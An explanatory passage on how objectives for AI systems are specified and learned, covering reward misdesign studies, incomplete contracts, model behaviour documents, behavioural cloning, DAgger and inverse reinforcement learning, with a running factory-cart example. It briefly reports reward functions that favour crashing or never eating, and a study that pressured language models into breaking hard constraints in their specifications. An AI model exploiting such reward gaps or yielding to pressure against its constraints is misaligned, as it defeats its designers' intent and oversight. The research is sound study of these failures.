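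A written objective can fail because it leaves out an attribute. It can also fail when an engineer knows exactly what the task requires but writes a reward function that favours the wrong behaviour.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this with 30 people, mostly graduate students, who were trained in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The task was set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The program had 200 steps and had to avoid hunger for as many of them as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty.

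Participants had to choose a numerical reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They could take a correct answer directly from the instructions by giving 1 whenever the program was not hungry and 0 otherwise. But 97 per cent added further rewards or penalties, usually to help the program learn. The researchers then computed the best possible behaviour under each participant's rewards. This was the right behaviour for 83 per cent of participants when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

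One participant ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty as best (a reward of 1), followed by being only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35) and both (−1). The ranking looks sensible, but under these rewards the best policy was never to eat, because the program adds up rewards over time. By staying at the water and drinking, it could collect 0.3 on most steps without risking a thirsty walk back from the food. About 83 per cent of participants ranked the situations in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

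Participants also tended to adjust their rewards until one particular learning algorithm learned well. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded version gave about 138,000 steps without hunger out of a million training steps, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted version. Rewards chosen this way no longer describe only the task, though participants may have had good reasons to choose rewards that suited their own algorithm.

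Researchers who had more than an hour and a more serious task than the grid did not do obviously better. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. They studied ten in detail and could calculate the relevant scores for nine. In seven of those nine, a car that drove well but crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stayed parked.

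A further calculation shows how much risk each reward function allows. Let *G* be the total reward for a trip and *p* the probability of arriving safely. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash)

Suppose a safe trip of one kilometre earns 10 points, a crash halfway loses 90, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the probability of a safe trip, *p*, is 0.9, which means nine safe trips for every crash, or one crash in 9.5 kilometres. An engineer might think 90 points is a severe penalty until they see this crash rate.

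Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply, and the others were for research, so nobody was about to put these cars on a road. Small penalties also have a practical purpose, because a program that is still learning crashes a lot and may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start with a small penalty and raise it to the realistic level as the program improves.

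All eight research teams that described their process had designed their rewards by trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 experts had done the same for their latest reward function. Trial and error finds the failures that somebody happens to see during testing. A more systematic check is to compare the reward function's ranking of possible outcomes with people's ranking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well the two agree, but the measure can mislead when people's stated preferences differ from what they believe.

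### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long worked with specifications they know are incomplete. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared why contracts and reward functions have gaps, and concluded that gaps in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable. Several of the reasons resemble the reasons operators leave requirements unstated. The parties to a contract cannot think of everything, cannot describe some conditions unambiguously, and sometimes prefer to wait until they know more. Writing everything down may also cost more than it is worth.

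Incomplete contracts can work because other sources fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A worker paid per box walks around the vase. A court would treat care for the employer's property as an implied term of the contract, and a worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. The robot lacks both the worker's knowledge of this unwritten rule and the worker's reasons to follow it.

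Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should probably accept a broken vase. If the vase is sacred to the patients, the right choice changes again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that a robust solution needs machines that can consult the norms of the people around them, as a human worker does, because no fixed list of rules would be long enough.

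The comparison has limits. A court usually fills a gap after something has gone wrong, when it has time to hear both sides and can order compensation. The robot has to decide before it reaches the vase. Compensation also makes an incomplete contract tolerable because money can repair much of the harm, but money can't do the same for the harm from a fire.

Economists have also concluded that it can be better to reward a measurable goal less. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may produce better teaching. By the same reasoning, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed, so that the less reliable rewards for cooperating with other drivers still influence how it drives.

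### Behaviour documents for language models

Developers of large language models cannot list every request users will make. Some now publish long documents on how their models should behave, with both firm rules and room for judgement. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI (2026) presents its document as a public framework that people outside the company can read and discuss.

OpenAI gives each policy and each instruction a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with the higher level. No user can override the hard rule against helping someone make a bomb, but a user can generally get a mocking speech about themselves, because the policy against abuse is only a default. OpenAI sets few hard rules and many defaults. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also contains a few hard constraints and leaves most other decisions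 to the model's judgement.

It is sensible for a specification to combine firm rules with judgement. Firm rules suit cases where a wrong guess would do serious harm and the developer can describe the forbidden act fairly well, while judgement suits the many cases that nobody foresaw. But relying on judgement means that the document alone does not determine what the model does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that principles that conflict or leave something open give considerable discretion to the people who rate a model's answers and to the training algorithm.

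*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) is the largest test of written specifications. Its researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another, and collected answers from twelve leading models. They found principles that contradict each other, wording open to several interpretations, and passages not detailed enough to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one. When the models disagreed strongly, their answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios.

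Checking for disagreement is therefore an easy way to look for gaps. A factory could ask several drivers what to do when a delivery blocks route B. If their answers differ, the instructions probably don't cover the case, but there may be a gap even if they agree, because they may all fill it with the same habit. Work in 2026 has also used language models to look for contradictions directly in the text, as in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026).

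Models also break rules that the documents state firmly. In *BMMS* (2026), researchers pressured models to violate the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4o violated 41.5 per cent of those in the Model Spec, and its much newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7 per cent. Two models with no connection to the document violated only 22.0 and 23.2 per cent. GPT-4o was over a year older than the version of the Model Spec tested, but GPT-5.5 was not. Every model, including those from neither company, did better on Anthropic's constitution, so its constraints were probably easier to follow. Anyone who relies on a written rule therefore needs evidence that the rule is right and that the system obeys it.

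### When a specification is enough

An incomplete specification is least risky in a closed setting, where the same kinds of situation recur. Leahy and colleagues contrast autonomous systems with a robot in an assembly plant, whose surroundings engineers control so strictly that they can predict everything it will do. The first specification for a closed setting may still be far from complete, as R1's was, but experts can work through the special situations because few new ones arise. On a public road, new situations keep arising, and Rueß and Burton expect gaps between the intended and the specified behaviour to remain.

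A written specification is also safer to rely on if somebody can check the result, including the parts that nobody specified. The checks need to include difficult cases, because many of the reward functions in Booth and colleagues' study failed only when food and water were far apart.

Checking helps only if there is still time to correct the error, as when a misconfigured order has not yet left the factory. Some errors, such as collisions, cannot be undone, so the specification has to be right the first time, at least about the acts that cause them. A few firm constraints can prevent many of these errors even if the rest of the specification is vague. For example, the rule "never pass the fire door" protects the door even if nobody has thought of the signature.

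A specification is safer when the system optimises it only weakly. A system that can redesign a whole factory has many more ways to exploit a gap in the specification than a cart that can only choose between three routes. A specification that has worked for years may therefore fail when a more capable system starts to follow it, so good results with an older system are weak evidence that the specification is complete.

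These conditions can partly make up for one another. In an open setting, frequent checks and reversible actions let people improve the specification over time, and a system can also treat the written objective as evidence of what its designers wanted rather than as a definitive statement of it. The cart meets most of the conditions, since the factory is fairly closed and there are only three routes. But damage to the fire door could go unnoticed until it was too late to repair, so the engineer has good reason to learn from the drivers' own trips as well.

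## Copying what operators do

The simplest way to use the drivers' trips is to copy what the drivers did. *Behavioural cloning* means training a policy to predict the operator's action from the situation. The operator doesn't have to explain anything, so the method suits tacit skills.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose what to record. The recording has to include whatever the operator reacts to, as well as what the operator does.
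2. Pair each action with the situation that prompted it, which usually came a moment earlier.
3. Fit a policy that predicts the recorded actions from the recorded situations.
4. Let the policy control the task, in a simulator if possible. A policy can predict the recorded actions well and still control badly.

### Learning to fly

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie built autopilots from recordings of people using a flight simulator. Bain and Sammut described the experiment in detail in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001). Three people each flew the same route 30 times. The route had seven stages: climbing to 2,000 feet, flying level, turning right, turning left back towards the runway, lining up, descending and landing. Whenever the pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator logged the positions of the controls along with measurements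 such as altitude, airspeed and compass heading. A flight could produce up to 1,000 of these events, and all the flights together produced about 90,000.

A pilot who pulls back the stick is reacting to something that happened a second or more earlier, or to something they expect to happen. The researchers couldn't tell which, so they paired each action with the simulator's state a fixed time earlier. When the autopilot flew, they delayed its actions by the same amount so that it wouldn't respond sooner than the pilot had.

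They then used C4.5, a program that builds *decision trees*, each of which is a series of questions about the situation that leads to an action. Each stage had four trees, one each for the elevators (which raise or lower the nose), the rollers (which tilt the wings), the thrust and the flaps, for a total of 28 trees in a complete flight. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot because people fly the same route in different ways. One pilot may stay level by adjusting the throttle and another by adjusting the elevators, and a mixture of the two might not work at all.

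One pilot's elevator tree for take-off kept the stick level if the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon or the plane was not moving, and otherwise pulled it well back. The nose usually ended up at about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot achieved, because it kept rising during the delay. The tree reproduced the pilot's result without containing the angle the pilot wanted, so anyone who read it as a statement of what take-off requires would get the angle wrong.

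Trees with no link between them could also work together. In the left turn, one tree tilted the wings, and another pulled the nose up further as the tilt increased.

A decision tree can also predict a cause from its effect. A plane at full thrust is usually fast, so airspeed predicts the thrust setting well. But an autopilot that set its thrust by the airspeed would give a slow plane too little thrust to speed up. *Pruning* a tree means cutting off branches that rest on few examples or add little accuracy, and heavier pruning can remove such a rule if a simpler one predicts almost as well. The researchers pruned each tree more and more heavily until it could no longer control the plane, then kept the smallest tree that still could. Pruning also removed many of the pilots' slips and hasty corrections, so the autopilots flew very smoothly.

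The researchers divided the flight into stages themselves and wrote the code that determined when one stage ended and the next began. The autopilots learned how to carry out each stage from the recordings, but the order of the stages came from a written specification.

### Why the autopilots were brittle

*Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) presented clones as a way to write down skills that experts could not communicate. But the controllers from its flight experiments, like those from *Learning to Fly*, were complicated and not robust.

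Sammut, who had worked on the original autopilots, came to the same conclusion. Bain and Sammut explain that a clone links situations to actions but contains nothing about what the actions are meant to achieve. It can therefore fail entirely in a situation that was not in its training recordings. Adding disturbances to the training flights helps somewhat, but nobody can record every disturbance.

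Researchers therefore began to separate the pilot's goals from the movements that served them. In Stirling's 1995 method, an expert rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each goal. The program uses these ratings to choose a control, and to choose a substitute if that control fails. A clone of an operator whose controls had always worked would have no example of how to respond to a failure. However, Stirling's method requires the expert to answer questions, which behavioural cloning was supposed to avoid.

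Adding goals to clones did not make them robust at first. Later systems learned both the pilot's target settings and how to reach them. These systems could fly in turbulence and reuse what they had learned on a route with new manoeuvres.

### How errors compound

A cart's mistakes change its position, whereas a forecaster's mistakes don't change the weather. After one wrong turn, the cart may face situations that no driver recorded.

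Suppose a trip consists of *T* = 50 steering decisions, and the cloned policy makes the wrong one in a fraction *ε* = 0.01 of the situations that the drivers met. This seems to imply *Tε* = 0.5 mistakes per trip. But the mistakes may all come at the first decision, where the cart leaves the store. If the policy gets that decision wrong half the time and the other 49 right, its average error rate is still 0.5 / 50 = 0.01. When the cart turns the wrong way, it enters a corridor that appears in none of the recordings, and it may get every later decision wrong too. Half of all trips then contain 50 mistakes, so the average is 25:

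*T*²*ε* = 50² × 0.01 = 25

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this as a general limit. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the operator's by at most *T*²*ε*, and on some tasks the difference reaches that limit. Doubling the length of a trip quadruples the limit.

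In most tasks, errors do less damage than this. For example, a program might write out a sequence of zeros and ones, working out each digit from the one before. An error makes every later digit wrong until another error reverses it. An error rate of 0.01 leads to about 9.4 wrong digits in a sequence of 50, according to a formula that Ross and colleagues quote. That is well below 25 but still many times more than 0.5.

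### Recording the learner's mistakes

The recordings lack these situations because a skilled driver rarely gets into them. Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is to let the learner get into them and have the operator provide the right action:

1. Record the operator and fit a first policy.
2. Let that policy control the task, and record the situations it reaches.
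3. Have the operator give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new policy to the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best on a separate test.

In the early rounds, the operator can take control for some steps, because a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in situations a better one would never reach.

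Now let *ε* be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most

*uTε*

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over straight afterwards. If a driver could get the cart back on course almost at once, *u* is about 1 and the limit is 0.5. If a wrong turn ruins the rest of the trip whoever is driving, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is 25 again. DAgger therefore helps only with mistakes that the operator knows how to correct.

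The two limits also use different error rates. A policy that must handle wrong corridors as well as right ones has more to learn, so its *ε* may be higher than 0.01. The number of rounds that Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to *T*.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It is harder to use in a factory, because the half-trained cart has to make real mistakes, perhaps next to the fire door. The drivers also have to say what they would do in situations they didn't get themselves into, and players of the sugar factory game answered that kind of question poorly.

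Newer robots learn from corrections and practice as well as demonstrations. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model first learned from demonstrations of jobs such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. It then learned from people who took over by remote control when the robot went wrong, and from whether the robot's own attempts succeeded. On some of the hardest jobs, this extra training more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate, so demonstrations alone had left much room for improvement.

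### Learning from the tasks operators pass over

Many operators mainly decide what to do next, rather than make continuous small movements as in steering. A recording of such a decision includes the options the operator passed over, which are also informative.

Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, turn each decision into a set of comparisons. Suppose three orders for parts are waiting. The assembly line will run out of the first part in 10 minutes, the second in 25 and the third in 12. The orders take 4, 2 and 9 minutes to load. The driver takes order 1, which produces four examples:

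| Comparison | Difference in time until the line runs out | Difference in loading time | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 minus order 2 | −15 | +2 | 1 (preferred) |
| Order 1 minus order 3 | −2 | −5 | 1 (preferred) |
| Order 2 minus order 1 | +15 | −2 | 0 (not preferred) |
| Order 3 minus order 1 | +2 | +5 | 0 (not preferred) |

In the first comparison, the driver accepted two more minutes of loading for a more urgent order. The driver's choice gives no information about whether order 2 or 3 should come next, so the two are not compared.

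Facts that apply to every order, such as how many carts are idle, would disappear in the subtraction, so the program adds them to each example separately. It then learns a function *f*(*i*, *j*) that gives 1 if the operator would prefer task *i* to task *j* and 0 otherwise. To make a new decision, it picks the task with the highest total

Σ*ⱼ* *f*(*i*, *j*)

and a second learned function decides whether to start that task now or wait. Because *f* only ever compares two tasks, a program that has watched drivers choose among three orders can also choose among thirty.

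Gombolay and colleagues first tried this on an artificial expert whose rules they knew. The expert assigned 20 tasks to two workers and switched between rules depending on what was causing the delay. After learning from five perfect schedules, the program was right at least 90 per cent of the time on average, both about which task to start and about when to wait. It did as well with 15 schedules in which the expert picked a task at random a fifth of the time. Random errors are fairly easy to overcome because they have no pattern, but a real operator's errors may well have one.

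### Defending a ship and running a labour ward

Gombolay and colleagues ran a test with people using a training game in which players protect a ship from missiles by launching decoys. A decoy that draws one missile away may steer another into the ship. Players gained 10,000 points for each missile they defeated and lost 5,000 for each hit on the ship and between 25 and 1,000 for each decoy. The players' experience ranged from general knowledge of the problem to professional training.

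The researchers chose 16 levels on which at least one player had stopped every missile, and took one such game from each. The program played each level after learning from the games on the other 15. It scored 87,540 on average, compared with 74,728 for the human players, and beat the average player on 12 of the 16 levels.

The program learned only from games in which the defence had succeeded, while the human average also included games in which missiles got through. Choosing good examples probably accounts for part of the program's advantage, so this doesn't mean that it played better than the people it copied. But a program that learns to play like the best players after watching 15 games is still useful.

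The other test involved nurses who run a labour ward, deciding which room each patient goes to and which nurse looks after her. Seven of them spent two and a half hours in total on a simulated ward, making more than 3,000 decisions. Fifteen other labour nurses then used the simulator while the program gave advice, recommending its highest-ranked options in one session and its lowest-ranked options in the other. The nurses accepted 88.4 per cent of the highest-ranked recommendations (114 of 129) and rejected 88.2 per cent of the lowest-ranked ones (112 of 127).

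The rejections are the weaker evidence because some of the bad advice was impossible to follow, such as putting a patient in an occupied bed. And a nurse who accepts a recommendation finds it good enough but might have chosen something else without it.

Some of the advice that nurses rejected revealed a gap in the recordings. Only one room on the ward had heart-monitoring equipment, so it was the best place for patients with heart problems. The program had no information about this equipment and sometimes sent those patients elsewhere. The simulator had taken a year to design, with workshops for nurses, doctors and medical students, but the researchers learned about the room only after the test had begun.

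Their method assumes that experts can name the factors they consider, even if they can't explain how they weigh them. But experts can also leave out a factor, as with the heart monitor, so the list of things to record, like any other specification, can be incomplete. If the recordings omit the monitor, the nurses' choices of that room will look arbitrary, and more recordings of the same kind will not help.

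Copying can also help when the objective is written down. In the ship game, where the score is known, Gombolay and colleagues used the learned policy to produce a first plan and then had an optimiser search for the best one. On average, this took less than a sixth of the time the optimiser needed alone. A labour ward has no comparable score, so the nurses' judgement had to be the test.

### An assistant for customer support

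Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a much larger case outside the laboratory. A software company gave its customer-support staff an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT language models. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. The study covered about 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 received the assistant.

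Its developers went beyond having it copy past conversations. They labelled each one with its outcome, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and marked those handled by the company's top performers. They also trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy or pointed to the right technical document. Good support workers do much that is hard to specify. For example, the best ones often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but avoids work on the wrong one.

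Workers got the assistant at different times, mainly because training places and licences were limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in performance between workers who had it and those who did not yet have it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Workers in the lowest fifth for skill solved 36 per cent more, while those in the top fifth solved no more than before. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

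This is what one would expect if the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, who had nothing to gain from their own advice. Less skilled workers also began to write more like skilled ones, which fits this explanation. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still did better than before they received it, so they had apparently learned something. But the assistant also provided links to the company's technical documents, and some of the improvement may have come from finding the right page faster.

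With the assistant, the top workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that its advice distracted these workers or tempted them to accept a quick answer instead of working out a better one. The harm could grow over time, because the company trains later versions on top workers' chats, which contain fewer new solutions the more these workers rely on the assistant.

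### When copying is enough

Copying operators often works well enough when new situations resemble those in the recordings. It suits customer support because millions of past chats cover most problems. The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little data on a situation, and the worker checked every reply before the customer saw it, so a bad suggestion wasted a few seconds. An autopilot that copies a pilot has neither of these safeguards unless someone builds them in.

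Copying deals well with mistakes that operators make independently. Suppose a junction has one correct turning and one wrong one, and each driver chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time. Among five drivers, the chance that most choose wrongly is about 6 per cent, so a policy that follows the majority does better than any single driver. This is one reason a clone can perform more smoothly than the person it copies.

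Voting does not help with a mistake that everyone shares. If all five drivers learned the same wrong turning from the same supervisor, the majority is wrong every time, and a thousand more recordings will only reinforce the mistake. Developers can reduce the problem by labelling examples with their results, as the support company's developers did, but then they need a measure of a good result. That measure is a written objective, which can have gaps. For example, a chat that a worker closes quickly may count as a success even if the customer has given up.

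If the cart drivers take B only out of habit, a cart that copies them wastes two minutes on every trip. When a delivery blocks B, an engineer could use DAgger, asking a driver what to do at the blocked corridor and adding the answer to the data. If the driver says C, the cart will learn to take C when B is blocked. But it won't learn whether to wait or take A when C is blocked as well, because that depends on why the driver chose C.

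## Inferring the goal behind the behaviour

To choose well when route B is blocked, the cart needs the drivers' reason for taking that route. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the reward function that would make observed behaviour sensible. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. A program that has found the reward function can work out a new policy when circumstances change, even for a blocked corridor that no driver encountered.

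Inferring the goal from behaviour also suits operators who know what matters but not how much. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They could list what a driver cares about, such as a safe distance from other cars and a reasonable speed, but had difficulty giving each item an exact weight.

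### Rewards that make the operator right

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an operator's policy the best possible one. Jordan Alexander (2018) explains the result in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Call whatever the operator does in each situation action 1. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

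(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

*R* lists the reward for each situation, and *P*₁ and *P*ₐ are tables of the probabilities that an action leads from one situation to another. *I* is the identity matrix, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (*I* − *γP*₁)⁻¹*R* is the total future reward from each situation if the operator's policy continues. The condition means that switching to another action for one step never increases this total.

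Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy is then equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that make the operator's action much better than the next best one, and that keep rewards small and mostly zero.

If passing the fire door counts as *d* extra minutes for the cart, route A counts as 4 + *d* minutes, and the drivers are right to take B whenever *d* is at least 2. When *d* is 5, A counts as 9 minutes, the same as C, and B is 3 minutes better than both. A larger penalty would not widen B's lead over the next-best route, because C would still be only 3 minutes behind. The two preferences therefore lead to a penalty of 5 minutes, although the drivers' choices are equally consistent with a penalty of 3 or 50.

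Abbeel and Ng's method does not need the true reward function. They described each policy by the averages of its *features*, measurable aspects of what happens such as minutes taken or fire doors passed. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, two policies with the same averages earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A program that finds a policy matching the operator's averages will therefore do about as well as the operator.

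The guarantee depends on the list of features. If the engineer records only minutes, a cart can match the drivers perfectly without ever taking B. The drivers average 6 minutes a trip, and so does a cart that takes A on 60 per cent of its trips and C on the rest (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6).

### Maximum entropy

When many mixtures of routes match the operator's averages, a program needs a reason to choose one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. It therefore adds no preference that the averages don't require. The result is a formula for the probability of a whole path:

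*P*(path) ∝ exp(*θ* · *f*)

where *f* lists the path's features, *θ* lists their weights, and the product is the path's reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and the probability rises exponentially with the reward.

If minutes are the only feature, this gives the cart's drivers a 40 per cent chance of taking A, 34 per cent for B and 26 per cent for C. The average is 6 minutes, as it should be, but the prediction is poor for drivers who take B every time. An engineer who notices this has good reason to ask what else is different about B.

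Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS data from more than 100,000 miles of driving. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the program predicted routes for the other 7,403 from their start and end points. Its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route on average, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. It matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on 53 per cent of trips, while the fastest route did so on 43 per cent.

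The drivers evidently cared about more than time, and the program learned some of their other preferences without needing the drivers to state them. But it could only learn about features on the researchers' list. If a driver avoided a street for a reason that wasn't listed, such as a rude doorman, the choice would have looked inconsistent.

### Noisy choices and Bayes' rule

The same exponential form works for single decisions. In the *noisy-choice model*, a person usually picks the best option but sometimes picks a worse one, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones:

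*P*(action) ∝ exp(*β* × value)

The number *β* represents how reliably the person picks the best option. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high *β* they almost always pick the best one.

Applied to the cart with *β* = 1, and with each minute counting as −1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Route | Value if only time matters | Probability | Value if the fire door costs 5 minutes | Probability |
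|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0.88 | −9 | 0.05 |
| B | −6 | 0.12 | −6 | 0.91 |
| C | −9 | 0.01 | −9 | 0.05 |

A driver who cared only about time would take B on about one trip in eight, and a driver who also cared about the door would take it on nine trips in ten. Each observed trip along B therefore favours the second explanation. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Bayes' rule to work out by how much:

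*P*(reward function | trips) = *P*(trips | reward function) × *P*(reward function) / *P*(trips)

The second factor on the right is the *prior*, the probability that the engineer gives a reward function before seeing any trips. Suppose the engineer gives the fire door only 10 per cent and time alone 90 per cent. After one trip along B, the probability of the fire door explanation is

0.1 × 0.91 / (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.12) = 0.46

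It rises to 87 per cent after two trips and 98 per cent after three.

Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of the Bayesian method. Ng and Russell's method returns the single most probable reward function under a prior that expects most rewards to be close to zero. The Bayesian method also keeps the probabilities of the alternatives.

A cart still has to act while the reward function is uncertain. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is best for the average reward function has the smallest expected loss. Before any trips, the average penalty for the door is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 minutes, so route A's total is 4.5 and the cart takes it. After one trip, the average penalty is 2.3 minutes, so A's total rises to 6.3 and the cart switches to B.

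Now suppose a delivery blocks B after three observed trips. The average penalty for passing the fire door is 4.9 minutes, which brings A's total to 8.9, slightly less than C's 9. The cart therefore takes A, even though the calculation gives a 98 per cent probability that the drivers want to avoid the door. This happens because the trips along B give little information about the size of the penalty. A firm rule against passing the door would send the cart along C, but this calculation only adds a penalty for passing it.

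### What the calculation assumes

Most importantly, the list must include the right explanation. If the drivers take B because somebody there signs for the parts, and skipping the signature counts the same as 5 extra minutes, the model predicts B with a probability of 0.95. This explanation fits the trips slightly better than the fire door does. But if the engineer never thought of the signature, the program still gives the fire door a probability of 98 per cent, and more trips would raise it further, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed explanations.

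The trips must also be independent evidence. Ramachandran and Amir treat them as independent by assuming that the operator always pursues the reward and follows a policy that does not change over time. If the later drivers simply followed the first, their trips add no evidence, however many the factory records, and the probability should stay at 46 per cent.

The choice of *β* matters almost as much. With *β* = 0.1, which represents drivers who choose rather carelessly, three trips along B raise the probability of the fire door explanation only from 10 to 16 per cent. Reaching 98 per cent would take about 35 trips. An engineer who overestimates how carefully drivers choose will therefore become confident too soon.

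Finally, the model treats mistakes as random. If all the drivers wrongly believe that route A takes 7 minutes, they will take B to save time, and the program will infer from their choice that they dislike the fire door.

In Ramachandran and Amir's experiments, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's on random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations. The choices came from simulated operators who behaved well but not perfectly. The method could represent any reward these operators had, so the experiments did not test the most worrying assumption, which is that the method can represent the operator's true reward.

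### The written objective as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function is also making a choice, and a program can reason about it in the same way. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written objective as evidence about what its designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write an objective if it leads to good behaviour in those settings:

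*P*(written objective | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

*V* is the average true reward a robot would earn in the design setting by following the written objective. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the cart's engineer could have written either "fewest minutes" or "fewest minutes, plus 5 for passing the fire door", and wrote the first. If route A was open at the time, the two objectives would have led to different routes. With *β* = 1, an engineer who cared about the door would have written the second with 95 per cent probability. In that case, the missing penalty is strong evidence that the door does not matter, and the probability that it does falls from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

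If the engineer wrote the objective before route A opened, both versions would have sent the cart along B. The engineer had no reason to prefer either version, so the missing penalty is not evidence, and the probability stays at 10 per cent. The same objective should therefore be interpreted differently depending on which situations its writer had in mind.

Calculating this exactly is hard, because the robot has to consider every objective the designer might have written and plan a route for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it instead. The robot works out how it would behave in the design setting if it followed the written objective, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if that behaviour were *β* demonstrations from a person. *β* is larger when the designer is assumed to be more reliable.

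The main example is a robot that must reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer has only dirt and grass in mind, so the written objective does not mention lava. The robot then arrives somewhere with lava. Any reward for lava, positive or negative, would have led to the same behaviour in the design setting, so the robot cannot tell from the objective whether lava is safe.

Knowing this is only useful if the robot plans cautiously. If it maximised the average reward, its uncertainty about lava could cancel out. Instead, it draws a sample of plausible reward functions and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them:

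best path = the path that maximises min over *w* of (*w* · *f*)

where *w* is the list of weights in one sampled reward function and *f* is the path's features. It worked better to take the worst case separately at each step of the path, because a single sampled reward function then didn't have to be pessimistic about every type of ground at once. The planner also needs a point of comparison, since a score of zero has no fixed meaning. The best comparison in their tests was with average behaviour in the design setting, which keeps an unsure robot close to what is familiar.

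Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The design maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and in the test maps 5 per cent of the squares were lava. When the robot could recognise each type of ground, inverse reward design reliably kept it off the lava, while a robot that took the objective literally could drive through it. In another version, one sensor classified lava as the target and a second classified it as grass. The two sensors had always agreed in the design setting, so the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both of them recognised.

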